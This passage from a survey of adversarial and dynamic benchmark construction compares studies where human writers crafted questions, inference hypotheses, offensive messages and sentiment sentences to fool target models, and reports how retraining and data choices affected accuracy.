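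The first column shows that training on questions written against a stronger target model lowers scores more on ordinary SQuAD questions. RoBERTa's score fell by 2.8 points when it trained on the BiDAF set instead of SQuAD, by 7.7 with the BERT set and by 10.7 with the RoBERTa set. As target models improve, the questions they get wrong become less like the ones people write without a model in the loop. Some of the drop may also occur because the same kind of writers, following the same instructions, produced SQuAD's training and test questions, which gives models trained on SQuAD an advantage.

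#### Adding the questions to SQuAD

In practice, few people would throw away 87,599 existing SQuAD questions to train on 10,000 adversarial ones. When Bartolo and colleagues combined the two, the loss on SQuAD disappeared and the ranking of the adversarial sets changed:

| RoBERTa trained on | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
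| SQuAD and the BiDAF set | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| SQuAD and the BERT set | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
| SQuAD and the RoBERTa set | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD and all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

When SQuAD was added to the training data, the questions written against the strongest target, RoBERTa, gave the best results on all three adversarial tests, though only by a few points. Bartolo and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the RoBERTa set alone fits too closely to its peculiar questions, and that a large supply of ordinary ones prevents this. Another way to put this is that the RoBERTa set leaves out much of the ordinary range of questions, which SQuAD supplies. The BiDAF set can serve as a complete training set because a weak target lets writers succeed with fairly ordinary questions.

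Even with all the data, some weaknesses seem specific to one kind of model. BERT scored slightly higher than RoBERTa on the set aimed at RoBERTa (54.2 to 52.7), while RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the set aimed at BERT (65.1 to 62.2). RoBERTa's 74.1 on the BiDAF set was close to the human score of 78.5, which left little room to test stronger models on that set.

People can still fool models that score well on these test sets. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a direct test, in which researchers randomly assigned new writers to different versions of RoBERTa and paid them $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 for each error that an expert confirmed. They calculated each writer's rate of confirmed errors and averaged these rates, so that the most productive writers would not dominate the result. Writers fooled the version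 trained on SQuAD 20.7% of the time, and the version trained on SQuAD plus all three adversarial sets 17.6% of the time.

That is a modest improvement, considering that the same addition had doubled the score on the RoBERTa set from 26.4 to 53.1 F1. The test set exaggerates the gain because it consists entirely of questions that a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa got wrong, which puts the SQuAD-trained version at a disadvantage from the start. The new writers were also free to look for weaknesses that the earlier ones had missed. (Neither rate is comparable with the 44.0% in the original collection, where writers had to keep trying until they won and no expert confirmed the errors.)

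### A randomized comparison

Bartolo and colleagues used existing SQuAD questions as their standard data. This saved money, but the standard and adversarial questions came from different people, in different years, with different instructions. If adversarial questions make better or worse training data, these differences may be the reason, rather than the target model.

Kaushik and colleagues avoided the problem with a randomized experiment. They randomly assigned each worker to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA (another pretrained network of that period), or with no model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that, say, the more imaginative writers all end up in one group, so differences between the resulting datasets should be due to the procedure.

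The procedure here includes a bonus for writers who beat the target. Before any checking, a question that beat the target cost 30 cents and one that failed cost 15 cents. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing the target's answers from the effect of the bonus, but in practice the two nearly always come together.

From the results, Kaushik and colleagues made three kinds of training set and matched them in size:

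- **Fooled:** adversarially written questions that the target got wrong.
- **Random:** a random selection of all adversarially written questions, whether or not the target got them wrong.
- **Standard:** questions from the writers who had no target.

They then trained several models on each kind and tested them in two ways. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets. This agrees with the transfer results above, where training on any of the three adversarial sets helped BERT and RoBERTa with the other two.

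The other test used MRQA, a collection of 12 question-answering datasets from a 2019 shared task. The datasets range from news and trivia to biomedical research, school exams and science textbooks, so no single group of writers or style of question dominates. Adversarial training data usually gave worse results on this test. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 datasets when trained on standard questions.

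A result on 9 of 12 varied datasets is hard to dismiss as an accident of one test. If anything, the 12 lean slightly towards adversarial data, because DROP's question writers worked with BiDAF as a target and a model filtered HotpotQA's questions after people had written them. If a project has money for one modest batch of questions and wants a model that copes with many kinds of text, this experiment is a good reason to collect them without a target model.

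### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

The random set makes it possible to separate the effect of trying to beat a model from the effect of succeeding, which adversarial collection normally combines. People trying to beat a model wrote all the questions in both the fooled and random sets, and the sets differ only in how many of the attempts succeeded. Comparing them shows the effect of success. The effect of trying shows up in a comparison of the random set with the standard set, because the random questions were not selected by whether they beat the model.

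Kaushik and colleagues found that the random set often produced a better model than the fooled set, even though every question in the fooled set marks a known weakness. There are at least three plausible reasons.

The most general effect of a fixed target is the loss of easy questions. The target had learned to answer those from its own training data, but a new model trained only on questions that fooled the target may never see them. This fits the first transfer table, where the model trained on the most strongly selected questions did worst on SQuAD. It would also explain why adding all of SQuAD removed the drop in performance.

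Selecting questions that fool the target also raises the share of faulty questions, by more than in the earlier calculation for two labels. If writers again get 5% of answers wrong and the target 30%, up to 15% of the answers in the fooled set would be wrong, compared with 11% for two labels, because a writer and a target rarely pick the same wrong answer from a whole passage. The share in the random set would stay at 5%. Spot checks would have removed only some of these faulty questions.

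Finally, whether a question fools the target depends partly on luck. The retraining experiment showed that another copy of the same target would have given the exact answer to up to a fifth of the questions that fooled the original. For a different model, such a question is no more useful than one that narrowly failed, so the label "fooled" is a weaker sign of usefulness than it appears.

If these explanations are right, the target is useful mainly because writers who see it answer an obvious question correctly will try a less obvious one. That question may be good training material whether or not it fools the model, so keeping only the questions that do is wasteful as well as harmful. Against RoBERTa, where 44% of attempts succeeded, Bartolo and colleagues could have kept more than twice as many questions for the same writing effort, although many of the extra ones would have been near-copies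 of the question that eventually succeeded.

The random set is not necessarily the best choice for every purpose. On the varied MRQA tests, writers who had never seen a target model generally produced more useful questions, so in a single round, trying to fool a model may also make the questions less useful. Test sets are different because their purpose may be to collect the cases that models get wrong.

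### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Bartolo and colleagues concluded that models trained on adversarial questions generalize well to ordinary ones, while Kaushik and colleagues concluded that such models usually do worse on a broad range of other datasets. Both conclusions fairly summarize what the researchers observed, but they address somewhat different questions.

| | Bartolo and colleagues | Kaushik and colleagues |
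|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | Existing ones from SQuAD | New ones by randomly assigned writers |
| Targets | BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa | BERT and ELECTRA |
| Adversarial questions used | Only those that beat the target | Those that beat the target, or a random selection |
| Training sets | 10,000 questions of either kind, or 10,000 to 30,000 adversarial ones added to all of SQuAD | Equal numbers of either kind |
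| Tests without a target | SQuAD and part of NaturalQuestions | Most of the 12 MRQA datasets |

The strength of the target model explains a good part of the difference. Bartolo and colleagues got their most favourable results with questions written against BiDAF, which is weaker than any target Kaushik and colleagues used. When the target was BERT or RoBERTa and the amounts of data were equal, Bartolo and colleagues also found that models trained on standard questions scored 7 to 11 points higher on SQuAD than models trained on adversarial ones.

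NaturalQuestions is a fairer test than SQuAD because its questions come from people who had not seen the passage, so neither kind of training data has an obvious advantage. On NaturalQuestions, training on the BiDAF set beat training on SQuAD by 1.6 points for BERT and 4.1 points for RoBERTa. Training on the BERT and RoBERTa sets gave lower scores than training on SQuAD in three of four cases, by up to 5.8 points, and a score 0.8 points higher in the other. For strong targets, the two studies' results are broadly similar.

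They also differ in whether the adversarial questions replace standard ones or supplement them. In the randomized study, models trained on one kind of question got none of the other. The combined training runs used both kinds and showed no loss on SQuAD. This does not contradict the randomized study, because adversarial questions can improve a model when added to standard ones even if they would be a poor replacement for them.

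A later result on MRQA suggests as much. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, adding all 30,000 adversarial training questions to SQuAD raised RoBERTa's average F1 from 60.9 to 64.2 on six of the 12 MRQA datasets, including SQuAD itself. About half of the gain came from NaturalQuestions, where F1 rose from 58.5 to 68.7, while scores on SQuAD and NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, hardly changed. But the experiment did not test the effect of adding 30,000 standard questions instead. Additional data of any kind might have helped, and standard questions might have helped more.

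The choice of tests also matters. Bartolo and colleagues used only the NaturalQuestions and DROP items that fit SQuAD's format, with a single stretch of text as the answer, which left fewer than 1,000 test questions from NaturalQuestions. They also tuned each model on a validation sample from the same dataset as the test. This is a reasonable test of whether the training data contain the necessary skills, but it is easier than testing on an unfamiliar dataset without tuning. Two datasets without a target also make a chance match more likely than MRQA does.

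The randomized study is stronger evidence on whether to spend a fixed budget on adversarial or standard questions for general use, because its two groups of writers were comparable. The transfer experiments are more informative about which target to choose and what happens when a large standard dataset already exists.

### Where one round stops

Bartolo and colleagues used three target models, each stronger than the one before, but these were not three rounds of dynamic collection. The BERT model that writers attacked was trained only on SQuAD questions, not on the ones that beat BiDAF. It was stronger than BiDAF because it had a different design and more pretraining. The static experiments therefore don't show what writers do once the target has been trained on their own examples.

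These results give some idea of how far a single update would go. After training on SQuAD plus the 10,000 questions in the BERT set, BERT gave exactly the right answer to only 43.7% of that set's test questions, even though they were of a kind it had just trained on. Writers in a second round could probably have kept using many of the same tricks, and it might have taken several updates before they needed new ones.

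A comparison at one dataset size also cannot show how the procedures would rank with more data. Standard questions may teach a model a lot at first and then become repetitive, while harder questions may help only once there are enough of them to reveal a pattern. The disadvantage that Kaushik and colleagues measured might therefore shrink or reverse as the dataset grows, even if the target never changes. Wallace and colleagues saw such a reversal in their NLI experiment, where data written against a fixed target did worse than standard data at first but better after 20 rounds.

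## Retraining the target after each round: studies of up to four rounds

A fixed target model keeps the same weaknesses throughout collection. In dynamic collection, researchers retrain the target between rounds to try to remove its weaknesses, so that writers have to find new ones. Four early projects did this for offensive messages, inference, hate speech and sentiment, and the target's error rate fell in all four. It is unclear how much of the fall came from retraining, because none of the projects had a second group of writers work against the original model for comparison.

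### The retraining loop

The procedure starts with a model M₁ and the data D₀ that it learned from. Round t then goes like this:

1. People write examples against the current target, Mₜ.
2. Other people label the examples, and the researchers correct or discard the disputed ones.
3. The researchers set part of the new examples aside as a test set for round t, which never enters the training data.
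4. They add the rest to everything collected so far: Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ + new examples.
5. They train Mₜ₊₁ on Dₜ, and round t + 1 begins.

The cycle of collecting examples and retraining the target has no set end point. Potts and colleagues suggest starting a new round when models perform as well as people on the existing rounds, but in practice most rounds ended when the project had enough examples.

Keeping the old data guards against what Kiela and colleagues call cyclical progress. Suppose writers fool the target with examples involving dates in the first round and negation in the second. A target retrained only on the second round's examples may lose what it had learned about dates and be fooled by them again in the third. For the same reason, Kiela and colleagues recommend testing new models on every round's test set, not just the latest.

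New examples can also have little effect when the old ones far outnumber them. Vidgen and colleagues started from 468,928 messages in 11 existing datasets and added only about 8,000 to 9,000 training examples per round. They therefore included each first-round example five times in the training data and each second-round example 100 times. Their third target scored about two points higher on the third round's test set than a model trained on the same data without the copies.

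For each round of their sentiment work, Potts and colleagues started again from the original pretrained network and trained it on old and new data together. They had first tried continuing to train the previous target on the new examples alone, which takes less computation, but this produced worse models. As the model learned their "neutral" category, its performance on the neutral sentences of older datasets collapsed.

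Some projects also use several models as the target, so that the examples depend less on the quirks of any one. Nie and colleagues rotated between copies trained with different random seeds, and Kiela and colleagues combined two different architectures in a fourth round of inference data. Dinan and colleagues used two models for a different reason. Their writers had to fool both the original model and the latest one, so that messages the original could already catch would not count. The rule made little difference, as fewer than 1% of the messages in their second and third rounds fooled the new model but not the old one.

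### Adversarial NLI

The largest of the four projects is *Adversarial NLI*, with 162,865 training examples from three rounds. Nie and colleagues changed a good deal between rounds besides the target's training data:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One BERT model | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Target's training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same plus FEVER and round 1 | The same plus round 2 |
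| Passages | 2,080 from Wikipedia | 2,694 from Wikipedia | 6,002 from Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides and an older NLI dataset |
| Attempts allowed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Attempts per error, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |

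(FEVER is a dataset of claims paired with evidence, which the researchers converted to the NLI format.)

The last two rows largely measure the same thing rather than two separate kinds of progress. The first target erred on 29.68% of attempts before verification, which implies an average of 1/0.2968 = 3.4 attempts per error. Raising the limit from five attempts to ten may also have increased the mean, since writers could persist longer with difficult passages. The higher limit cannot explain the change in the median, because both medians are below five.

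Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on increasing amounts of the new data to measure its effect on accuracy. The scores below are percentages of correct labels. An asterisk marks the model or group of models that writers tried to fool in that round.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
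| + round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| + round 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| + round 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| + round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| + round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| + round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

The starred scores are low by construction because the test sets contain only verified model errors. The first is exactly zero because there was only one target. The other two are above zero because a sentence that fooled one RoBERTa copy did not always fool the rest, but they are still well below the 33% expected from guessing, so the copies evidently shared most of their weaknesses. BERT, trained on nearly the same data, scored 32.6% and 33.4% on these two test sets. The writers therefore still produced examples that were especially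 hard for RoBERTa, even though the copies had different random seeds.

A round's training data helps most with that round's own test set, but it also helps with earlier ones. For example, the second round's data raised BERT's score on the first round's test by 13 points. The data helps much less with examples people write in later rounds. Training on the first round raised BERT's score by less than four points on the second round's test and by half a point on the third's. BERT is the better model for this comparison because the later examples weren't selected for having fooled it. But the later tests consist entirely of errors by a stronger model, so a more ordinary sample of new attacks might have shown a larger benefit.

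Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three tests. The full model scored only a couple of points higher on rounds 2 and 3, at 48.9% and 44.4%. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult the tests are. It also means that the adversarial hypotheses have artifacts of their own. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI performed at about chance on the new tests, so SNLI's giveaway words no longer predicted the label, but a model trained on the new data could use other regularities in the hypotheses.

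### Replacing ordinary data with adversarial data

Adding data usually helps, whatever its source. To separate the kind of data from the amount, Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MultiNLI with their entire adversarial training set and kept the total the same. RoBERTa's accuracy, on development sets in the first three columns, was:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
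|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI and MultiNLI | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Same total, about a sixth of it adversarial | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

They conclude that adversarial data is more efficient than ordinary data. It plainly is on adversarial tests, but scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. When they repeated the comparison with less data in total, the model trained on the adversarial mixture scored 0.5 points higher on one part of MultiNLI, 0.1 points lower on the other and 0.2 points lower on SNLI.

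A neutral result still somewhat favours the adversarial data, because SNLI and MultiNLI training examples resemble their own test examples more closely. However, removing a sixth of the 943,000 ordinary examples was unlikely to lower scores much, since going from the smaller total to all 943,000 had added only about a point. The new examples also came with longer passages from other sources. Ordinary hypotheses about the same passages, which nobody collected, might have produced some of the same gains.

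RoBERTa did worse when trained on the adversarial data alone, scoring 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on MultiNLI, compared with 92.6% and 90.8% after training on those two datasets. The lower scores are still fairly good, given that the adversarial data was a sixth the size and included no examples from either test's own source.

The clearest improvement outside the project's own tests was in numerical reasoning. On a published set of NLI stress tests, adding the adversarial data to SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER raised RoBERTa's accuracy in this category from 62.1% to 80.6%. Writers in the first two rounds had often used dates and quantities. Scores on antonyms rose by four or five points, while those on negation and misleading word overlap stayed about the same. The adversarial data seems to have fixed particular weaknesses more than it improved inference in general.

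### How much of the fall came from retraining?

The verified error rate fell by more than half between the first and second rounds. Between those rounds, Nie and colleagues also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger network, and trained it on FEVER as well as the first round's examples.

The accuracy table allows a rough estimate of how much the new architecture and FEVER mattered. All the examples in the round 1 test had fooled BERT, but RoBERTa got 54.0% of them right without any adversarial training. If people had submitted the same sentences to this RoBERTa, 46% of the original errors would have remained, for an error rate of about 8.4%. The rate measured in round 2, after retraining, was 8.07%. Without retraining, the true rate would have been higher than 8.4%, because writers would have adapted to RoBERTa and found errors that BERT does not make. Still, the new architecture and FEVER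 could account for a large part of the fall in the error rate.

The second and third rounds are easier to compare because both used RoBERTa. The overall error rate rose slightly, from 8.07% to 8.60%, as the passages became more varied. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell by about a seventh, to 6.92%. This fall is probably the best estimate of what one update did, but the researchers also raised the pay as the rounds became harder, and writers may have become better with experience, which would hide some of the target's improvement.

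The rounds are hard to compare as training material because the third has six times as many examples as the first. Nie and colleagues therefore cut the rounds to equal size, and found that data from later rounds still trained better models. The updated target could explain this, but so could the new passages.

The project cannot show that a changing target is better than a fixed one, because it had no group of people who kept writing against the original BERT. It also had no group who wrote without a model, which would have tested whether later rounds needed a target at all. Both groups would have needed to use the same passages in each round.

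### Offensive messages, with a comparison group

Dinan and colleagues did have a group that wrote without a model, and they simply asked this group to write something offensive. Their project was much smaller, with 3,000 messages from this group and three rounds of 1,000 adversarial messages each.

The original target was a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Writers tried to compose messages that it marked as safe but that would be unacceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, but the points had no cash value. Before training, the researchers mixed the offensive messages with nine times as many safe ones from ordinary chat.

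The average score fell from 4.56 points out of five in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Because every message also went to the original model, there is a record of how the same messages would have done against a target that never changed:

| Share of messages that fooled | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Both the original and the latest model | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% |

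These results are strong evidence that retraining made the target harder to fool. The writers' messages got past the original model more often in the third round than in the first, so the writers were not running out of ideas. All the targets had the same architecture, so a better network does not explain the change either. Testing the messages on the original model is not quite the same as having a static comparison group, though, because people who only had to fool that model would have written different messages. The results also don't show which messages would have made better training data.

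The researchers compared adversarial and standard messages as training data by training the same kind of model on one or the other, always together with the Wikipedia comments. The scores are F1 for the offensive label, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that the model flags).

| Test | Original model | 1 standard round | 3 standard rounds | 1 adversarial round | 3 adversarial rounds |
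|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.0 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 83.3 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 59.9 |

(The zeros belong to models that the messages had to fool in order to enter the test.)

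After one round, models trained on the two kinds of data did equally well on standard messages. After three, the model trained on standard data was ahead by about four points, both on those messages and on the Wikipedia comments. Dinan and colleagues think their last adversarial model had specialized too much in adversarial messages. On the adversarial tests, the models trained on adversarial data did better, and their lead grew with each round. The model trained on three rounds of standard data caught most of the first round's attacks but almost none of the third round's.

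Much of this is the benefit of training and testing on the same kind of message, so the most informative number is the 32.1 in the last row. That model was trained on attacks from the first round only, yet it did better on third-round attacks than a model trained on three times as many standard examples, which scored 13.7. The third-round attacks should also have been harder for it, because they had already fooled the second round's model, which is closely related to it. So some of what it learned from the first round carried over to attacks written later against a different target. The size of the advantage is uncertain, however, because each round's test has only 100 offensive messages.

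The improvement did not carry over to a new format. In a final round, people continued an existing conversation instead of writing a single message. In one example, a speaker mentions a love of reading and the other replies "reading the menu doesnt count", which is harmless on its own but insulting in context. The share of messages that fooled both the original and the latest model rose from 18.3% to 76.8%. The latest model had never learned to use the preceding conversation, and writers immediately exploited this.

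### Hate speech over four rounds

Vidgen and colleagues ran the longest of the four projects, collecting 41,255 entries in four rounds of about 10,000. Roughly twenty trained writers worked over four months for £16 an hour. Every target was a RoBERTa model, so the architecture did not change between rounds as it did in *Adversarial NLI*, but the instructions did. In the first round the writers wrote whatever they liked. In the second they received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, in the third they took inspiration from real hateful posts, and in the fourth each focused on one targeted group.

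From the second round on, half the entries were perturbations, which are minimal edits of existing entries that reverse their labels. For instance, a writer could add "not" to an attack or direct it at the local council instead of an ethnic group. Writers made these edits without seeing the model's predictions, so only half of the later data is adversarial in the usual sense.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
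|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that the round's target got wrong | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| F1 of the round 1 target on this round's test | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| F1 of the round 2 target | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| F1 of the round 3 target | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| F1 of the round 4 target | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

(F1 here is the average of the scores for the hateful and non-hateful labels.)

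The error rates include the perturbations, so part of the drop after the first round may have occurred only because writers no longer used the model's feedback for half of their writing. The F1 scores suggest that the first update helped, but not broadly. The second target did well on entries like the first round's and gained about 12 points on the second round's test, but it was no better than the original model on the third and fourth rounds' tests.

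The big improvement on those two tests came with the third target, the first to learn from perturbations. A model trained only on the second round's roughly 8,000 examples scored 77.4 on the third round's test and 74.9 on the fourth's, close to the final target trained on everything. The improvement may not be due to the perturbations alone, because the same round also introduced the list of weaknesses, and its examples count 100 times in the training data.

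The copies may also explain why progress stopped. By a rough count, they made up about 60% of the third target's training data. The fourth target's data added a single copy of the third round's examples, well under 1% of the total, so the fourth target was nearly the same model as the third. Vidgen and colleagues chose these proportions because they worked best on the development sets, and suggest that the unchanged error rate hides some improvement because the writers had become more skilled. Either way, the last round is a weak test of how much another update can help.

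Keeping the data from earlier rounds helped mainly on the first round's test. A model trained only on the fourth round scored 72.3 on that test, about 20 points below the final target. It scored only 69.6 on the fourth round's test, so the fourth round's data alone was not enough even for attacks from that round.

Vidgen and colleagues also tested the targets on an outside benchmark, HateCheck, whose 3,728 short cases test particular abilities, such as distinguishing a slur used as an attack from one quoted in criticism. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first target to 95% for the fourth. The second target correctly classified 91% of the hateful cases but mislabeled a third of the harmless ones as hateful, perhaps because 65% of the first round's entries were hateful. HateCheck is not an entirely independent test, because it targets many of the same weaknesses as the list that writers received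 in the second round, and 21 entries in the collected data match its cases apart from capitals and punctuation.

### Sentiment: found sentences and edited ones

Potts and colleagues used no writers in the first round of *DynaSent*. They used a RoBERTa model to search real Yelp reviews for sentences that it had probably misclassified. Half of the selected sentences were ones the model classified as positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. Five people then labelled each sentence. This is closer to adversarial filtering than to adversarial writing, but the labelled sentences were used to train the next target model as usual.

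In the second round, people on Dynabench wrote sentences to fool the retrained model. The two rounds together have 121,634 sentences. The original model disagreed with the majority label on 47% of the first round's sentences, and writers fooled the retrained model about 19% of the time. Comparing these figures reveals little about the effect of retraining, because the first round searched for sentences the model was likely to get wrong, while the second asked people to write them.

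Retraining raised F1 on the first round's own material from 33.3, which is chance, to 81.4, compared with 88.0 for people. Scores fell on two large sets of product and business reviews, from 79.7 to 73.1 and from 76.6 to 72.5. The new data does not account for all of this drop, because the researchers had also greatly reduced the number of older reviews in the training set.

The older tests were questionable too, because they count three-star reviews as neutral, and such reviews often mix praise and complaint. Potts and colleagues had people relabel a well-known set of film review sentences that had similar problems. A majority chose "neutral" for only 44 of the roughly 230 sentences officially labeled neutral. A model that learns a stricter meaning of "neutral" will lose points on tests that use a looser one.

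Writers found a weakness in the task that more training could not have fixed. The model could answer only positive, negative or neutral, while the verifiers could also choose "mixed", so a sentence such as "I cook my caribbean food and it was okay" could defeat any prediction. Mixed sentences made up 18% of the second round's training set, up from 4% in the first.

The comparison between editing a real sentence and writing from scratch comes from small pilot rounds. Some editors changed only a few words and others nearly everything, but almost none submitted the original or ignored it completely. The editors also used a larger vocabulary, and their longer sentences were not the only reason, since the difference remained in samples with the same number of words.

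People who wrote without a starting sentence tended to repeat themselves. Many found they could fool the model by reporting somebody else's opinion and then denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of sentences follow this pattern. Potts and colleagues dropped the condition after the pilots and kept its sentences out of the development and test sets. The repetition is a good argument for providing a starting sentence, but the evidence comes from the texts themselves. The researchers did not train separate models on the two kinds of sentence to see which was more useful as training data.

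### Dynabench as shared infrastructure

Running such rounds requires a website that can return a large model's predictions within moments, a way to send examples to verifiers, and a way to replace the target. Building all this for one dataset is expensive. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* announced a public platform for this on September 24, 2020. A project still had to supply a target model, texts to write about and people to do the writing, but Dynabench handled the rest and could connect to paid workers as well as volunteers.

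Two extensions made the platform more general. *Dynaboard*, added in 2021, let people upload models for evaluation on the platform's own servers and also measured their speed, memory use and robustness. Project owners could then use the uploaded models as targets, so a new round could begin against the best system submitted. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) replaced months of programming for each new task with a short configuration file. By then the platform had hosted 24 tasks and 38 rounds of collection, with 559,229 examples from 5,595 workers. Its projects included the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues.

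Not all of this activity was adversarial. A translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used the platform only to upload and rank models. This kind of use seems to have lasted. MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks, took over Dynabench from Facebook and planned to host contests about dataset quality on it. After 2023, it put the platform and those contests under one working group. *BabyLM*, a challenge to train language models on small amounts of text, also used Dynabench for its rankings. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the platform appealed because people could keep submitting models after the deadline.

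Adversarial collection is still part of Dynabench's official purpose. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page names Dynabench as the working group's platform and lists goals that include better support for experiments with large language models and finding sustainable funding.

The term "dynamic benchmark" now has a broader meaning. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) applies it to tests such as LiveBench, which automatically produce new questions every week or month so that models cannot have seen them in training. These tests don't require anyone to fool a model. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and other embodied systems, connects the two meanings by calling Dynabench the clearest precedent for evaluations in which a system's failures determine the next version of the test.

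Repeating the original studies would now require a different source of workers. Nie and colleagues hired their writers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and Potts and colleagues found their verifiers there. Amazon set its permanent closure for September 30, 2026.

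## The 20-round experiment comparing all three methods

Wallace and colleagues compared three groups of writers over 20 rounds. One group faced the original target model throughout, one faced a retrained model, and one wrote without any model. None of the four early projects had compared the first two. Wallace and colleagues suspected that one to three rounds had been too few to judge the method, because a single round may teach a model only a few new things, while many rounds together might cover most of what the task requires.

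The answer turned out to depend on when one looks. After four rounds, standard data trained the best model. After 20, dynamic data did.

### Ten passages and three groups of writers

To make 20 rounds affordable, Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages as premises, each a paragraph like the one about Michael Faraday. Each group, or arm, of the experiment wrote about 550 hypotheses per round, or about 11,000 over 20 rounds and 1,100 per passage. *Adversarial NLI*, by comparison, has about 15 training examples per passage. Writing 1,100 hypotheses for each of its nearly 10,800 passages would take almost 12 million hypotheses, or about $12 million for one arm at the dollar per example that Kiela and colleagues estimated.

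Using a small number of passages therefore simulates a much larger project. A model trained on hundreds of new statements about the same paragraph can improve noticeably from one round to the next, and writers soon have to look beyond the obvious facts. Using so few passages also limits how far the results apply to other texts.

The writers labelled each hypothesis as entailed or not entailed, and verifiers checked the examples in all three arms. After each round, the researchers retrained the dynamic arm's target model on all the verified examples the arm had produced so far.

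Both adversarial arms started with the same RoBERTa model, already trained on existing NLI data. Any difference between their first-round datasets therefore came from the writers or from chance, and gives a rough idea of how much two groups' data can differ even when they write against the same model.

All three arms kept every verified example, so the comparison avoids the harm that keeping only successful attempts had often caused in the one-round randomized study.

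To compare the three methods, the researchers trained RoBERTa on each group's accumulated data and tested it on hypotheses that experts had written separately, without a model, about the same ten passages. This test is fairer than most in the earlier projects because none of the three groups wrote it and nobody chose its examples for having fooled RoBERTa.

The expert-written test may still favour adversarial data a little. Experts writing a good test probably try to cover many kinds of inference and avoid the first fact that comes to mind, as writers also do when an obvious sentence fails to fool a model. The standard arm might have done better on a test written by ordinary workers with ordinary instructions.

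### Accuracy after four rounds and after twenty

In the first four rounds, which produced about 2,200 hypotheses per arm, standard data was the most useful. This agrees with the one-round randomized study of question answering. The standard arm then levelled off, while the dynamic arm kept improving. By the end, the dynamic arm performed best, followed by the static arm and then the standard arm.

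After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data got 84.4% of the expert test right. People got 93.2%. Wallace and colleagues summarize the advantage over standard data as 26% fewer errors, which is easy to mistake for a gain of 26 percentage points. The actual gain follows from the error rates. The dynamic model was wrong on 100 − 84.4 = 15.6% of the examples. If this is 26% less than the standard model's error rate, then

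standard error rate = 15.6 / (1 − 0.26) = 21.1%,

and the standard model's accuracy was about 78.9%. (Rounding in the published figures could move this by about 0.2 points either way.) The dynamic data therefore added about 5.5 points. In other words, out of every 100 test sentences, the standard model got about 21 wrong and the dynamic model about 16, while people got about seven wrong. The switch from standard to dynamic data closed a little under two fifths of the gap between the standard model and people.

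The ranking may have changed because standard data stops teaching the model new things sooner than dynamic data does. A model that has never seen the paragraph about Faraday can learn a good deal from plain statements about his mother's name or his father's trade, and standard writers produce many of these. By the tenth round, they have probably written most of them several times. The dynamic method may start more slowly because its writers spend part of their effort on unusual sentences before the model has learned the usual ones. Later, the bonus gives them a reason to try something else. In measurements of the texts, the dynamic examples were more varied and had fewer annotation artifacts, which supports this explanation.

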